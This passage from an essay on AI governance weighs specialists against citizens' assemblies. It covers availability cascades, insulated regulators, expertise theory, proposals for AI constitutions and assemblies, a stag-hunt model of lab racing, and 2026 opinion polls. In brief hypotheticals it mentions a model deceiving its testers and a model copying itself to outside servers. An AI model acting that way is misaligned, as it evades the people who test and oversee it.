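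Leicht would like several narrow groups instead of a movement, with each group speaking for one constituency on one issue. He admires Encode, a youth organisation that has made progress with legislation on child sexual abuse material, and he suggests similar groups for workers and for artists concerned about copyright. Other causes can't easily take over a single-purpose group, and its blunders don't reflect on safety researchers. Encode's record since then helps his case, because it co-sponsored SB 53, a milder successor to SB 1047 that Newsom signed later in September 2025.

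But these groups appeal to Leicht partly because outsiders wouldn't see them as mainly about AI safety. If they took money from AI safety funders and the public found out, they would face a worse astroturfing charge than a movement that had been open about its aims.

### How a scare feeds itself

Leicht's fear of slogans has an older, more general counterpart in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (Kuran and Sunstein, 1999), which explains how a society can come to fear the wrong thing even though most of its members behave sensibly. People judge how likely something is partly by how easily an example comes to mind, which psychologists call the availability heuristic. In an availability cascade, talk about a danger makes examples easier to recall, so the danger seems more likely, and people talk about it more.

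Social pressure speeds this up. People with little information of their own adopt what others seem to believe, which is often reasonable. They also pretend to agree or keep quiet to avoid disapproval.

The simplest model shows how copying can be reasonable and still go wrong. Suppose each resident of a town has private evidence about whether a waste dump is dangerous, and that evidence points the right way 70% of the time. They give their opinions one after another. If the first two agree, the third does best to side with them even when her own evidence points the other way, because two pieces of evidence outweigh one. The fourth therefore learns nothing from the third's opinion and does the same, as does everyone after.

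The first two residents are both right with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 and both wrong with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. If they disagree, their opinions cancel out and the next two start afresh. So the town ends up copying the wrong answer in 0.09 ÷ (0.49 + 0.09) of cases, about 16%, however large it is. If several hundred residents had written down their own evidence before hearing anyone else's, the majority would almost never have been wrong.

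Kuran and Sunstein's main example is Love Canal in New York State, where a company had buried more than 21,000 tons of chemical waste and a neighbourhood later grew around the site. After the canal overflowed in 1976, newspapers reported residents' fears. In early 1978 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) confirmed low levels of carcinogens in basements near the dump but found no threat. Lois Gibbs, a local housewife, went door to door organising protests. That August the state's health commissioner declared an emergency and asked pregnant women and children under two to leave. Other residents then asked why they were considered safe. The governor, in a close re-election race, agreed to move 239 families.

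By then anyone who questioned the danger risked being treated as part of a cover-up. In 1980 an expert panel endorsed none of the reports of serious health effects, but this had no appreciable influence on events. President Carter ordered the relocation of another 700 families that May, and later in the year Congress passed the Superfund law to clean up waste sites across the country. Congress had allocated $13.6 billion to the work by 1994, although Kuran and Sunstein considered it unproven that Love Canal had ever posed a significant risk to anyone.

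New York's health department later followed up former residents and found more premature births and birth defects than expected in some groups of their children, though the numbers were small. Both the alarm of 1978 and the confident dismissal of 1999 now seem partly wrong.

Kuran and Sunstein call people who set out to start a cascade "availability entrepreneurs". The organisers Leicht worries about fit the description, and so do companies that publicise huge damages awards to win support for limits on lawsuits. These campaigns can do good. Suppose global warming is serious but people who say so get treated as fanatics. Others who privately agree will keep quiet, and nothing will happen until someone makes the subject respectable. Soares describes much the same silence when he complains about advocates who sound embarrassed by extinction risk.

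A worry that spread through a cascade can still be correct. At Love Canal, scientists could check the fear against soil and water samples. Researchers can likewise measure a data centre's water use, but they can't measure the probability of extinction this way, so the theory is more useful against everyday worries about AI than against the largest one. Cascades can also stay within a small group of activists who share a political aim. Specialists who read the same essays and attend the same conferences are exposed to this too, and excluding the public from policymaking won't prevent cascades among them.

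### A small body of insulated officials

Kuran and Sunstein want officials to be better insulated from sudden public demands, but they also want value judgements to stay democratic. They would let a government regulate coal-fired power stations before bicycles, even if regulating bicycles would save more lives, provided the public has the facts and has thought about the choice.

Stephen Breyer, then a federal appeals judge, had already proposed a way to insulate regulation from public alarm, in lectures in 1992 and in a book the next year, *Breaking the Vicious Circle*. In the circle that Zubler (1994) describes in a review of the book, ordinary people misjudge small risks, and Congress responds with strict and inconsistent laws. Gaps in the science force regulators to make assumptions that look arbitrary, so the public trusts them less and demands more.

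Some of the results were absurd. At a toxic dump in New Hampshire, an extra $9.3 million was spent to raise the number of days a year that children could safely eat the soil from 70 to 245, although no children ate it or were likely to. A rule on fire protection in aircraft cabins cost about $100,000 per life saved, while one on hazardous waste cost $4.2 billion, or 42,000 times as much. Sewage rules meant to save one life every five years would have caused two extra cancer deaths a year by encouraging incineration.

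Breyer proposed a prestigious new career path for civil servants, who would gain experience in several agencies. Some would then form a small central group with the authority to compare risks and set priorities for the whole government. He hoped they would earn trust by doing the job well, as the armed forces had. At Breyer's Supreme Court hearings in 1994, Senator Joe Biden called him "presumptuous and elitist". In his book, Breyer answers this kind of objection by arguing that Congress and the public can follow a few clear policy choices more easily than many scattered decisions, so a central body would give them more control.

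Zubler found the economics unassailable but thought the remedy was more open to challenge. Breyer thought that people reading a drug label want to know what to do, not the odds of harm. Zubler replied that people take medicines for different reasons and have different attitudes to risk, so one answer from Washington may suit few of them. Rachel's Hazardous Waste News, an environmental newsletter hostile to the plan, quoted Breyer's admission that regulators' assumptions can reflect what presidents, Congress or interest groups want. Moving the regulators to a central office wouldn't necessarily remove those influences.

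The judge Stephen Williams, in another review titled *Breaking the Vicious Circle*, thought Breyer had almost completely neglected interest groups. This is the most serious criticism for AI, because officials whom voters can't reach may still meet lobbyists every week, and Culpepper's work suggests that business does best when nobody else is paying attention. Breyer's idea has still lasted, and Pierce (2023), in *An Expanded Version of OIRA Can Ensure Democratic Accountability*, proposes putting it into practice by enlarging the White House office that reviews regulations.

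An insulated body could still regulate AI strictly. In 1990 the public worried about industrial pollution of rivers and barely noticed radon, an invisible radioactive gas that seeps into homes, while the EPA's experts ranked radon far higher. If the public similarly underrates the risk of extinction from AI, as many specialists believe, insulated officials might be stricter than voters would ask them to be. But Breyer's comparisons depended on estimates of cost per life saved. An AI agency would have to weigh suicides linked to chatbots, which a coroner can investigate, against an engineered pandemic that hasn't happened. Its officials would rely much more on their own judgement, which would be harder for anyone else to check.

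### What death counts leave out

The psychologist Paul Slovic has spent much of his career studying whether public fears are mistakes. He and his colleagues asked several groups to rank 30 activities and technologies by risk. Members of the League of Women Voters put nuclear power first, and experts put it twentieth. The lay respondents knew that nuclear power killed few people in an average year, but they also considered whether a danger was involuntary, dreaded, poorly understood, hard to control or able to kill many people at once.

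The qualities on Slovic's list are reasonable things to care about. A thousand separate road deaths and one accident that kills everyone in a town of a thousand count the same in a table of fatalities, but the accident also destroys a community. Advanced AI scores high on nearly all of these qualities, so a body that ranked risks only by expected deaths would leave out much of what troubles people about it. Kuran and Sunstein accept that such preferences should count if people hold them after reflection and with accurate information.

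Kahan, Slovic and colleagues (2006) go further in *Fear of Democracy*, their review of Sunstein's later book *Laws of Fear*. They argue that people form beliefs about danger that fit and reinforce their picture of a good society, which they call cultural cognition. They think this explains better than Sunstein's account of mental errors why people differ so much over risk and why experts disagree with one another. If they are right, cost-benefit analysis by experts removes the public's values from the law but, by implication, leaves the experts' own values in place, where fewer people will notice them.

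In *Two Conceptions of Emotion in Risk Regulation*, Kahan attributes the disagreement to different views of emotion. Sunstein sees fear as a quick substitute for careful thought that often misleads, while Kahan thinks fear can be how a person recognises a threat to something she values, and that education and discussion can improve it. In *Cultural Evaluations of Risk*, Kahan and Slovic (2006) conclude that a real commitment to democracy forbids simply dismissing popular perceptions as failures of reasoning.

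Some judgements of fact are still better than others. A toxicologist with strong political views knows more toxicology than her neighbours, and a voter can't work out from his values whether a model has learned to deceive its testers. Kahan and colleagues also offer what they consider the best defence of Sunstein's plan. If risk laws become a way for one group to declare its way of life superior to another's, dry calculation by officials may at least keep the peace. People who have watched American arguments over guns or vaccines might find that defence sufficient.

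### Caring about AI without knowing much about it

By 2026 it was no longer clear that specialists could keep AI policy to themselves, whether or not they should. In *AI populism's warning shots*, the technology writer Jasmine Sun (2026) argues that people who care a lot about AI no longer tend to know a lot about it. For years most people who followed AI policy were interested in the technology. Sun now expects most people who protest about AI or regulate it to care mainly about how it affects causes they already had. Senator Bernie Sanders can cite AI to support public health insurance, and the Pentagon can cite it to support more control over private companies. In February 2026 Sun heard people in Washington complain that policymakers were paralysed, but by late March those policymakers were scrambling to draw up an AI agenda.

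Sun defines AI populism as a worldview that treats AI as an elite political project to be resisted. People who hold it believe billionaires are pushing AI onto an unwilling public, so evidence that a chatbot is useful or a driverless taxi is safe doesn't change their view. Sun's friends in the industry object that a ban on data centres only sends construction elsewhere. She thinks they are probably right but miss the point, because people with no other influence will use whatever means they can find.

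This supports Leicht's diagnosis, but Sun draws a different conclusion. She thinks it is largely too late for the AI community to fix its public messaging, and the only peaceful outcome she can see is a grand bargain that addresses the public's main fears and shares the gains. She admits she doesn't know what that bargain would look like.

The political scientist Dave Karpf agrees that experts no longer control AI policy, but he wants to stop the term "AI populism" from catching on because it groups someone who throws a firebomb with people who attend zoning meetings about a data centre. He compares it to calling both Donald Trump and Bernie Sanders populists, which in his view delayed plain talk about Trump's authoritarianism. He argues that the two kinds of AI critic have almost nothing in common except that both cause trouble for the industry, which benefits if the violence of one discredits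 the other.

He is right about the firebombs, but he overstates how separate the peaceful groups are. Yudkowsky and Soares met Sanders at MIRI's offices in February 2026. Karpf's advice to companies is more persuasive. He says that an industry this large will face some kind of backlash, and that slow public hearings give people a legitimate way to resist. English machine-breakers smashed looms when the law forbade them to form unions. On that view, specialists who want to work in peace should welcome public hearings, even when the hearings delay their work.

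### What specialists can offer

The case for giving specialists the leading role rests on speed, secrecy and technical difficulty. Speed is the most obvious reason. Brazil's consultation on its AI bill took more than 240 days, and a developer can replace its best model in less time. Within about two years, the changes Leicht lists, such as the shift from training to longer computation on each question, altered which rules made sense. A standing group of specialists can notice such a change and revise a technical standard before a larger forum has held its first meeting. This is a good argument for letting specialists adjust rules quickly, but a weaker one for letting them decide how much danger to accept, because that decision doesn't need to change with every model.

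Some of the evidence can't be made public. If testers find that a model can guide a novice through making a pathogen, the record of the test is partly a set of instructions. Testers may also need to see trade secrets or a system that its developer hasn't announced. Only a small number of vetted people can handle such material. Secrecy is a reason to limit the number of seats, but it doesn't justify giving them all to specialists. Elected members of intelligence committees see military secrets without being soldiers or spies, and a handful of citizens could go through the same vetting.

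Technical difficulty is the better reason for specialists to lead. A law that applies only to systems trained with more than a certain amount of computation can miss a dangerous system that gets its ability some other way, and the loophole may depend on how the law defines a single word. The companies' lawyers will spot the loophole when most voters don't, so a forum without its own technical staff has to rely on the companies to explain what its rules mean.

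Developers and independent specialists shouldn't count as the same kind of expert. A developer's claim to a seat rests on what its staff know about how they trained a system, what it did in tests and what a proposed rule would cost. Policymakers need this information, but they can get it without giving developers a part in the decision, just as courts hear witnesses with money at stake without putting them on the jury.

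Independent specialists have a claim to help weigh the evidence, because they can say that a test was poor or a risk too high without hurting their employer's sales. But they can often judge only what a developer chooses to show them, so their independence is much more useful if the law gives them a right to inspect the system.

Developers and their critics are also hard to separate, because they often share a history and a set of beliefs. In the survey of AI safety experts that Transformer describes, the researcher Daniel Filan said that people would be suspicious if people deeply worried about climate change had founded all three of the biggest oil companies. A researcher who leaves an AI company to advise a government may also still own shares in that company.

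## The case for giving seats to affected groups and ordinary citizens

One remedy for such conflicts of interest is to seat people from outside the field. Advocates often mention affected groups and citizens chosen by lot together, though the two have nearly opposite qualifications. A nurses' union can send a delegate who knows what a diagnostic system does on a night shift, and its members can strike if officials ignore her. A citizen chosen by lot has no members to please and no political career. Claudia Chwalisz, the founder of DemocracyNext, which promotes citizens' assemblies, told the Denizen podcast that assembly members can't stand for re-election, so they need no campaign money and escape the lobbying that comes with it. The delegate's job is to represent her members' interests, whereas a citizen chosen by lot shouldn't use her seat to speak for her employer.

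Affected groups are easiest to seat when everyone can see who is affected. Taiwan now holds an assembly for each category of AI risk, according to Audrey Tang, its first minister of digital affairs. Organisers bring in people harmed by that kind of system and work out with them the conditions under which it may operate. This can work for online scams or faulty benefit decisions, but not for a catastrophe that nobody has yet suffered. Extinction would affect everyone, and since no organisation represents all of humanity, a random sample of people comes closer to doing so.

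Organisations are better placed than citizens' assemblies to follow up on a decision. A union can check two years later whether a ministry kept its promise, but most assemblies will have disbanded by then. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* also argues that research on AI and democracy concentrates on random selection and deliberation and neglects the enduring publics that shape how people act together.

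### Where expertise ends

Whether these people belong in the technical part of a decision depends on what counts as expertise. By the end of the twentieth century, sociologists had spent thirty years showing that certified scientists are not the only people with relevant knowledge. Collins and Evans (2002), in *The Third Wave of Science Studies*, accept that result and think it dealt with the "problem of legitimacy", the public's resistance to decisions made by a closed circle of experts. But they think it also created a "problem of extension", because the research didn't show how far beyond those experts participation should extend.

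Collins and Evans define expertise by experience, so someone who has worked closely with a thing for years is an expert in it, with or without a degree. They reject the phrase "lay expertise" as an oxymoron because it suggests that anybody might have some. One of their cases is the sheep farmers of Cumbria, in north-west England, where radioactive rain fell after the Chernobyl accident of 1986. The farmers were experts in hill grazing, though nobody had certified them, and government scientists gave them instructions without drawing on their knowledge. Cumbrians who only ate lamb also had a strong interest in the outcome, but they had no expertise to offer the scientists.

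By this test, a radiographer who has spent three years correcting a diagnostic system is an expert on how it fails, but someone who uses a chatbot every day to write emails is not. Collins and Evans add that experts by experience belong to small specialist groups and aren't spread through the population, so a lottery will nearly always miss them. If one adult in 10,000 has long experience of the system under discussion, an assembly of 100 people chosen at random has about a 1% chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰). A forum that wants people like the radiographer therefore has to invite them or ask their unions to do so.

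The test also disqualifies many scientists. On a disputed and highly technical question, Collins and Evans give authority to the "core-set", the people doing the relevant experiments or theory, of whom there may be a dozen. A professor of computer vision isn't in the core-set on whether a language model deceives its testers, and may know little more about that question than a well-read citizen.

Collins and Evans separate expertise from political rights. In their view, a citizen's claim to help decide how much danger to accept doesn't depend on special knowledge, so she keeps it even if she lacks relevant experience. They also point out that politics moves faster than scientific agreement, so politicians must decide who the experts are while scientists are still arguing. AI researchers disagree about the largest risks, so whoever picks the experts to brief a forum has a good deal of influence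 over what it concludes.

### A consultation in three tiers

In July 2026 more than 200 economists and AI researchers signed "We Must Act Now", a statement calling on economists, policymakers and technology leaders to steer AI towards benefiting society. A month later the political theorist Hélène Landemore objected, in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, that society appears in the statement only as a beneficiary. She would prefer a worldwide series of in-person assemblies, which *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern* (Landemore, Sorota and Tang, 2023) had already called for. But she doubts there is time, so she proposes starting with something quick and replacing it with something better if events allow.

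The quick tier would use the chatbots people already have. ChatGPT alone passed a billion monthly users in June 2026. Companies would ask users what they want AI to do, what it should never do and who should govern it. The models would turn the answers into a draft constitution within months, and organisers could report the results by region to show where people disagree. In the next tier, people would discuss the draft with one another online in real time, facilitated by AI systems. The slowest tier would consist of local and national assemblies, with referendums where possible, leading to a global assembly that could ratify, amend or replace everything the earlier stages produced.

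Landemore compares the result to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court can enforce but governments and campaigners cite against those who violate it. She expects countries that refuse to take part to lose access to joint safety research, diplomatic credibility and favourable deals on chips. Losing chip deals would be a bigger threat to a middle-sized country than to the United States. The United States has roughly 75% of the world's AI computing capacity and China has another 15%, according to The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026).

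### A witness for rivals

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for slower progress in AI and promised independent evaluators the kind of access employees have. OpenAI's Sam Altman made the same promise within hours. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore and Tang (2026) argue that agreement among executives won't stop the race, because each lab fears its rivals and Washington and Beijing fear each other. The race between the two governments also gives American labs their best excuse for resisting regulation at home.

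They describe both races as a stag hunt, a game theory problem from a story by Jean-Jacques Rousseau. If all the hunters stay at their posts, they will catch a stag and eat for days. Any of them can leave to catch a hare, a small but certain meal, but then the stag escapes. Every hunter would rather have the stag, but one who doubts that the others will stay will go after the hare. Here the stag is AI development slow enough to be made safe, and the hare is the lead that a lab or a country gets by racing on alone.

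A hypothetical example shows how much a lab's decision to slow down can depend on trust in its rivals. Suppose a lab gets a payoff of 4 if every lab slows down, 3 if it races, whatever the others do, and 0 if it slows down while any rival races. It should then slow down only if it thinks there is more than a 75% chance that all its rivals will too. If it has four rivals that decide independently, and it thinks each is 90% likely to slow down, the chance that all four will is 0.9⁴, or about 66%, so it races. If it thinks each is 95% likely to slow down, the chance is about 81%, so it slows down, even though no lab's aims have changed.

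This works only if racing alone is worth less than slowing down together. If a lab expects to build superintelligence first and keep control of it, it might value racing alone more, and no assurance about its rivals would hold it back. Game theorists call that a prisoner's dilemma, and the usual remedy is an authority that can punish labs that race. Landemore and Tang reply that a temporary lead might ruin everyone, including the leader. More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies have asked the US government to support an international slowdown. Many insiders therefore seem to agree, though it is less clear whether the people who approve the training runs do.

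Rival AI companies and governments need to be able to see what the others are doing, and they need a witness they all believe. The evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit could do some of this monitoring. But Landemore and Tang argue that evaluators who are engaged by the labs and judge by the labs' own thresholds can't reassure a rival company, let alone a rival government. They want the witness to be a citizens' assembly that reflects humanity's diversity and is independent of both labs and national governments.

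An assembly like that would not belong to either side in the race, unlike an American or Chinese agency. But its members couldn't inspect a training run themselves. Beijing would still have to trust whoever told them what was happening inside an American lab, so the choice of evaluators would be just as sensitive. An assembly that only observes would also have no power over a lab that breaks its word. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US advocacy group, sees the same problem with outside testers, who she says can't change how companies behave without other tools. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would place evaluators inside the labs. Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026) lists who would license and pay them among the bill's open questions.

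### A council to choose constitutions

AI developers write documents, often called constitutions, that set out the values and rules they train a model to follow. In *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, Kevin Frazier (2026), a law scholar at the University of Texas, proposes a People's AI Constitution Council of 100 randomly selected Americans, who would choose three such documents. The proposal relies on the government's existing power to decide what it buys, since a company that wanted federal contracts would have to train its models to follow one of them.

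Members would serve for two years, after a three-month briefing on AI. They would choose from constitutions submitted by AI labs, non-profit and university research groups, or any member of the public who collected 100,000 electronic signatures. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, would check the submissions for gaps and dangers and test how models behaved under each one. The chosen constitutions would stay in force for two years unless AI advanced so far that CAISI recalled the council to amend them. Companies could refuse and forgo the contracts, but Frazier expects few to do so, and thinks private customers would come to prefer models that meet the same standard.

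Frazier asks for a representative group, which at this size requires more than a simple lottery. Filling 100 seats by lottery would leave a minority that makes up 1% of the population without a member 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). Organisers can correct for this with quotas, but only for the characteristics they think to include.

The plan would put more pressure on developers than Landemore's, since losing a contract would hurt them sooner than losing their reputation. Its weaknesses arise before the vote, because experts from government and industry would compile the training materials and developers would probably supply the most polished candidates. Collins and Evans distinguish the expertise needed to contribute to a field from the expertise needed to talk usefully with those who do. Three months might give members some of the second kind, enough to ask why a clause is there, but hardly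 enough to notice a clause that all the candidates lack.

### Values beforehand, review afterwards

A narrower proposal would give assemblies only the work that suits them. Xiyue (2026), in *What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, separates four jobs that people tend to group as AI governance: stating values, diagnosing a technical incident, choosing an emergency response, and reviewing afterwards whether institutions acted legitimately.

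Assemblies would state how much risk a society will bear and for what purpose, and they would handle review. Deciding on acceptable risk takes reflection, and slowness does little harm outside an emergency. Assemblies would not diagnose problems. If a model starts copying itself to outside servers, somebody has to find out how within hours, using specialised knowledge and perhaps details that would help an attacker.

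Emergencies require speed but also tempt officials to exceed their authority. Xiyue proposes that an assembly help set the limits of emergency action in advance. It might agree that officials may halt a training run for 30 days without a court order but may not read users' private conversations to investigate it. In an emergency, officials could then act at once, and an assembly would later judge whether they stayed within the limits. Drawing new members for the review would be sensible, because those who set the limits have a reason to think well of them.

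### One decision taken apart

Suppose a rule bars developers from training a model further once it can complete, unaided, half of the AI research tasks that take a skilled person a week. A lab wants to keep training a model that completes 45% of them. This rule is hypothetical, but the problem already exists. Nine of the twelve leading AI companies have set capability thresholds, according to The Korea Times, but they share no benchmark. The Business Times' *If AI has a one-in-five chance of destroying us* reports that companies moved their thresholds as competition grew.

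The lab's request involves at least six questions, and the four designs give them to different people.

| Question | Fact or value | Three tiers | Assembly as witness | Constitution council | Values and review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What can the model do, and what would more training add? | Fact | Nobody named | Independent evaluators | The lab, with tests by CAISI | Specialists |
| How likely is serious harm past the limit? | Fact, though experts disagree | Nobody named | Independent evaluators | CAISI | Specialists |
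| How much of that risk is worth running? | Value | Chatbot users, then assemblies | The assembly | The lab, unless a constitution covers it | The assembly, in advance |
| If a test is borderline, which mistake is worse? | Value, inside a technical method | Nobody named | Someone other than the labs | CAISI, in practice | The assembly, if anyone asks it |
| May this lab continue now? | Both | The lab, at some cost to its reputation | Each lab and state, once it trusts the others | The lab | Officials, within the agreed limits |
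| Did everyone behave properly? | Both | Anyone who cites the global constitution | Evaluators, with the assembly as witness | CAISI | An assembly |

Frazier's council has the most power over companies but little over this decision, because a constitution governs how a model behaves, not how capable it may become. Landemore's consultation could produce a clear principle, such as a ban on systems that people can't switch off, but nobody would be responsible for judging whether a given model breaks it. Xiyue's division covers every row but leaves open what would make officials respect the limits. A legislature could combine these proposals by writing an assembly's limit into law and having inspectors check whether models comply.

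Douglas's argument about borderline tests is a problem for any plan that gives facts to specialists and values to citizens. Suppose the evaluators think there is a 5% chance that the lab's model has passed the limit and their test has missed it. If missing a real breach is 9 times as bad as wrongly stopping a lab, they should stop the lab only when the chance of a breach exceeds 1 ÷ (1 + 9), or 10%, so training continues. If it is 99 times as bad, the threshold falls to 1% and training stops. The two decisions rest on the same evidence and differ only in how much worse a missed breach is taken to be.

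An assembly could choose that number in advance and leave the evaluators to apply it. That answers the objection for this one choice, but evaluators make many others, such as which tasks to include, how much effort to put into getting the model to succeed, and whether a task it completed with a small hint counts as unaided. Someone also chose the limit of "half". No assembly can rule on all of these. The evaluators could report how the result changes when they make each choice differently, and citizens could then spend their time on the two or three choices that change it. This is consistent with Douglas's advice to involve the public while a study is under way.

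### Speed and secrecy

The most common objection is that assemblies are too slow. Frazier's three-month briefing alone could last longer than a model leads the market. Vergne's *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse* suggests panels that can reconvene at short notice and several juries working in parallel. DemocracyNext sees some merit in the delay, since deliberation may slow things down just enough for a decision to gain legitimacy and take account of safety. But this benefit is unlikely to reassure a company with a competitor a month behind.

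The acceptable level of danger, unlike a technical rule, doesn't need revising with every new model. Frazier similarly argues that legislation should target outcomes rather than features such as a model's number of parameters. Ordinary people already talk about outcomes, but someone still has to translate those outcomes into tests and redo the work whenever the technology changes.

Secrecy matters less for setting values than for the other jobs. Members can decide how much risk of an engineered pandemic is tolerable without seeing instructions for making a pathogen. Reviewing officials' decisions is harder. If officials halted a training run because of a secret finding, an assembly can't judge them properly without some access to that finding, and the same officials may decide what it sees. Vetting a few members would help, but it would make those members less representative of the public.

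### Who answers, and who asks

Landemore's first tier would consult an enormous number of people, but only those who use chatbots. Suppose, generously, that a quarter of the world does, and that 70% of users but only 40% of everyone else would let AI systems make medical decisions. The consultation would show 70% support, while true support would be 47.5% (0.25 × 70 + 0.75 × 40), and surveying another billion users wouldn't narrow the gap.

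Landemore concedes that the document would have limited legitimacy. She points out that men wrote most early democratic constitutions without women, and that later generations corrected the exclusion instead of starting again. But women won the vote through decades of campaigning, and she justifies the quick tier on the grounds that there may not be that much time. The slower tiers would answer the objection better, provided they take place.

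The models that summarise the answers are biased too. An investigation by *The Economist*, which Landemore cites, compared 25 leading models with people in 88 countries and found that the models often gave answers reflecting more extreme values than the average respondent's. Some models' answers were more secular or more individualist than those of any society. She suggests having models from different companies debate the draft and keeping a record of their disagreements. The debate would help less if the models all shared the same biases, and she admits that a few labs would control them all.

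The companies' control over the process is a more serious problem. They would choose the wording, hold the data and decide when to stop, and their record is mixed at best. In 2023 Anthropic and a non-profit partner drew up principles with about 1,000 Americans and trained a model on them, but a small internal team, with help from the model and a few outside experts, wrote the constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026. OpenAI funded ten experiments in public input in 2023, and Landemore, who advised the programme, says they fell far short of what the company's reach could have supported. She wants the United Nations to convene the final assembly so that companies don't end up owning what they started. But that would protect only the last stage, and the companies would already have shaped the first draft.

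Jessica Dai, who studies public feedback on AI, would give the public influence without a seat. In *Who is the public?*, Dai (2026) reasons that evaluations already affect important decisions, so people's reports of their own experiences could too if researchers turned them into evaluations. This suits harms that people notice, such as a chatbot giving a patient dangerous advice, but nobody can report from experience that a model is about to pass a capability limit.

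### Answering to no one

The philosopher Cristina Lafont supports public deliberation, including citizens' assemblies, but doesn't think assemblies should have the power to decide. Lafont (2017), in *Can Democracy be Deliberative & Participatory?*, argues that the two usual reasons for giving them power conflict. One reason is that evidence and discussion improve members' judgement, but by that reasoning power should go to whoever judges best, which could be specialists, who know more, or a group that adds foreigners or leaves out biased citizens. The other reason is that members are like the rest of the population, but they often change their minds during weeks of briefing and then no longer think as the rest do.

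Voters cannot choose an assembly member who shares their views or remove one who doesn't, as they can with a politician. If 100 strangers set a capability limit that delays medical research, a cancer patient who disagrees cannot vote them out. Lafont (2020), in *Against Anti-Democratic Shortcuts*, likens the idea that assembly members represent people by being ordinary to the populist idea that a leader embodies the people. The Nation's *Can We Save Democracy?* makes a similar criticism of Landemore's book *Politics Without Politicians*, which would replace elected politicians altogether. Her plan for AI is much milder, since its results would not be legally binding and might go to referendums. The objection applies more strongly to Frazier's council, whose choice would take effect without a vote by anyone else.

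Defenders of citizens' assemblies can answer that people already defer over AI to strangers who work for the companies. A hundred citizens deliberating in public look fairly accountable compared with a developer's staff writing a constitution. But this shows only that an assembly would be better than the present arrangement, while Lafont compares assemblies with elected government. Many people may also be content to defer to those who know more. Rose cites a survey in which Americans trusted independent experts more than the federal government or the industry to set guardrails for AI.

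Equality by Lot's *Democracy Without Shortcuts, A Critique. #2* (2024) disputes that the public would have to defer blindly. If a chamber chosen by lot worked alongside an elected one, its proposals would face public scrutiny both before and when they reached the politicians. For AI, that could mean an assembly proposes the capability limit and a legislature votes on it. The cancer patient and the lab's lobbyists would then both have a representative to write to.

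## Whose judgement about AI has proved sound

People who want specialists to lead AI policy say the public misreads AI, and people who want citizens included say specialists have blind spots. Opinion polls show what each group believes, but forecasts are a stricter test of judgement, because after a year or two anyone can check them against what happened.

### American opinion in 2026

Most Americans think AI is moving too fast. In a September 2026 poll by the Associated Press-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research, 64% answered "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow", as the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* reports. The poll covered 2,140 adults between 24 and 28 September, according to TRT Haber's *ABD'lilerin yüzde 64'ü yapay zekanın çok hızlı geliştiğini düşünüyor*, and majorities of both Democrats (76%) and Republicans (54%) chose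 "too fast". About eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, but only 45% said the same of competing with China.

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found 73% of adults concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival" (38% very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned). But when asked which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% chose AI agents doing so on their own.

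The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania surveyed 1,330 adult citizens between 17 February and 20 March 2026. In the survey, 65% said the government had done too little to regulate AI, and 8% said it had done too much. The Brighter Side of News' *Americans are increasingly concerned about AI* also breaks down the answers by the effect people expected AI to have on the country. Among those who expected a very negative effect, 83% said the government had done too little, compared with 43% of those who expected a very positive one. This suggests that even some people who are optimistic about AI want more regulation.

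Even so, in a September 2026 poll that asked 1,502 registered voters how much they cared about 13 issues, AI came last. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports that the sponsor was a new organisation launched by Alex Bores, who had been a top target of the AI industry during his failed run for Congress in New York. Bores presumably wanted AI to rank higher, so the low ranking is more believable than a high one would have been. The poll also found that voters in both parties wanted the public, rather than Silicon Valley billionaires, to decide AI's future. If the question used those words, few people were likely to choose the billionaires.

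### Opinion in other countries

Americans are among the most worried people in the world about AI. Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) covers 25 countries, with 28,333 interviews outside the United States between January and April 2025. The median shares across the countries were 34% more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, 42% equally concerned and excited, and 16% more excited, according to eWeek's *Americans Most Worried About AI’s Global Impact*. Italians, Australians, Brazilians and Greeks were about as worried as Americans, while South Koreans and Indians were more hopeful.

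Worry about careers follows a different pattern. YouGov found that 40–49% of young adults in Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States worried about AI's effect on their future careers, compared with 23–38% in Denmark, France, Germany, Italy and Spain. Italy is near the top of Pew's list but in the less worried group here, perhaps because people can dislike what AI is doing to daily life and still expect to keep their jobs.

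In June 2026 the research firm Public First polled 15 countries, including Germany, Japan, Nigeria and Vietnam. GZERO Media (2026) reports that people ranked AI as a greater worry than immigration, energy security and geopolitical rivalries. When Trippenbach and colleagues surveyed their five countries in June 2025, people ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. Concern about AI may have risen in the meantime, but the two surveys also compared AI with different problems, and people could rank it above immigration and below war at the same time.

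The best evidence that opinion has changed comes from a question Pew has repeated in the United States since 2021. The share of adults more concerned than excited about AI rose from 37% that year to 52% in 2026, while the share more excited than concerned fell from 18% to 9%, according to TechSpot.

### Why the polls clash

Sampling error, the chance variation in who answers, explains little of the disagreement between polls. Annenberg's margin of error was 3.5 percentage points, and differences in what pollsters ask can produce much larger gaps, as four surveys about catastrophe show.

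Rethink Priorities' *British Public Perception of Existential Risks* (2024) asked people to name the three most likely causes of human extinction in the next 100 years, without suggesting any. About 9% mentioned AI. YouGov ran a much larger survey for Anthropic in November and December 2025, with 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over. According to The Decoder's *Over half of Americans fear losing both their jobs and their independent*, 64% feared job losses and 27% feared a rogue AI destroying civilisation, the least common of the fears listed. The table also includes Quinnipiac's poll and The Argument's, which asked how likely extinction was.

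| What people had to do | Who answered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Name likely causes of extinction unprompted | British public, 2024 | About 9% named AI |
| Choose fears from a list | Americans aged 16 and over, late 2025 | 27% chose rogue AI destroying civilisation |
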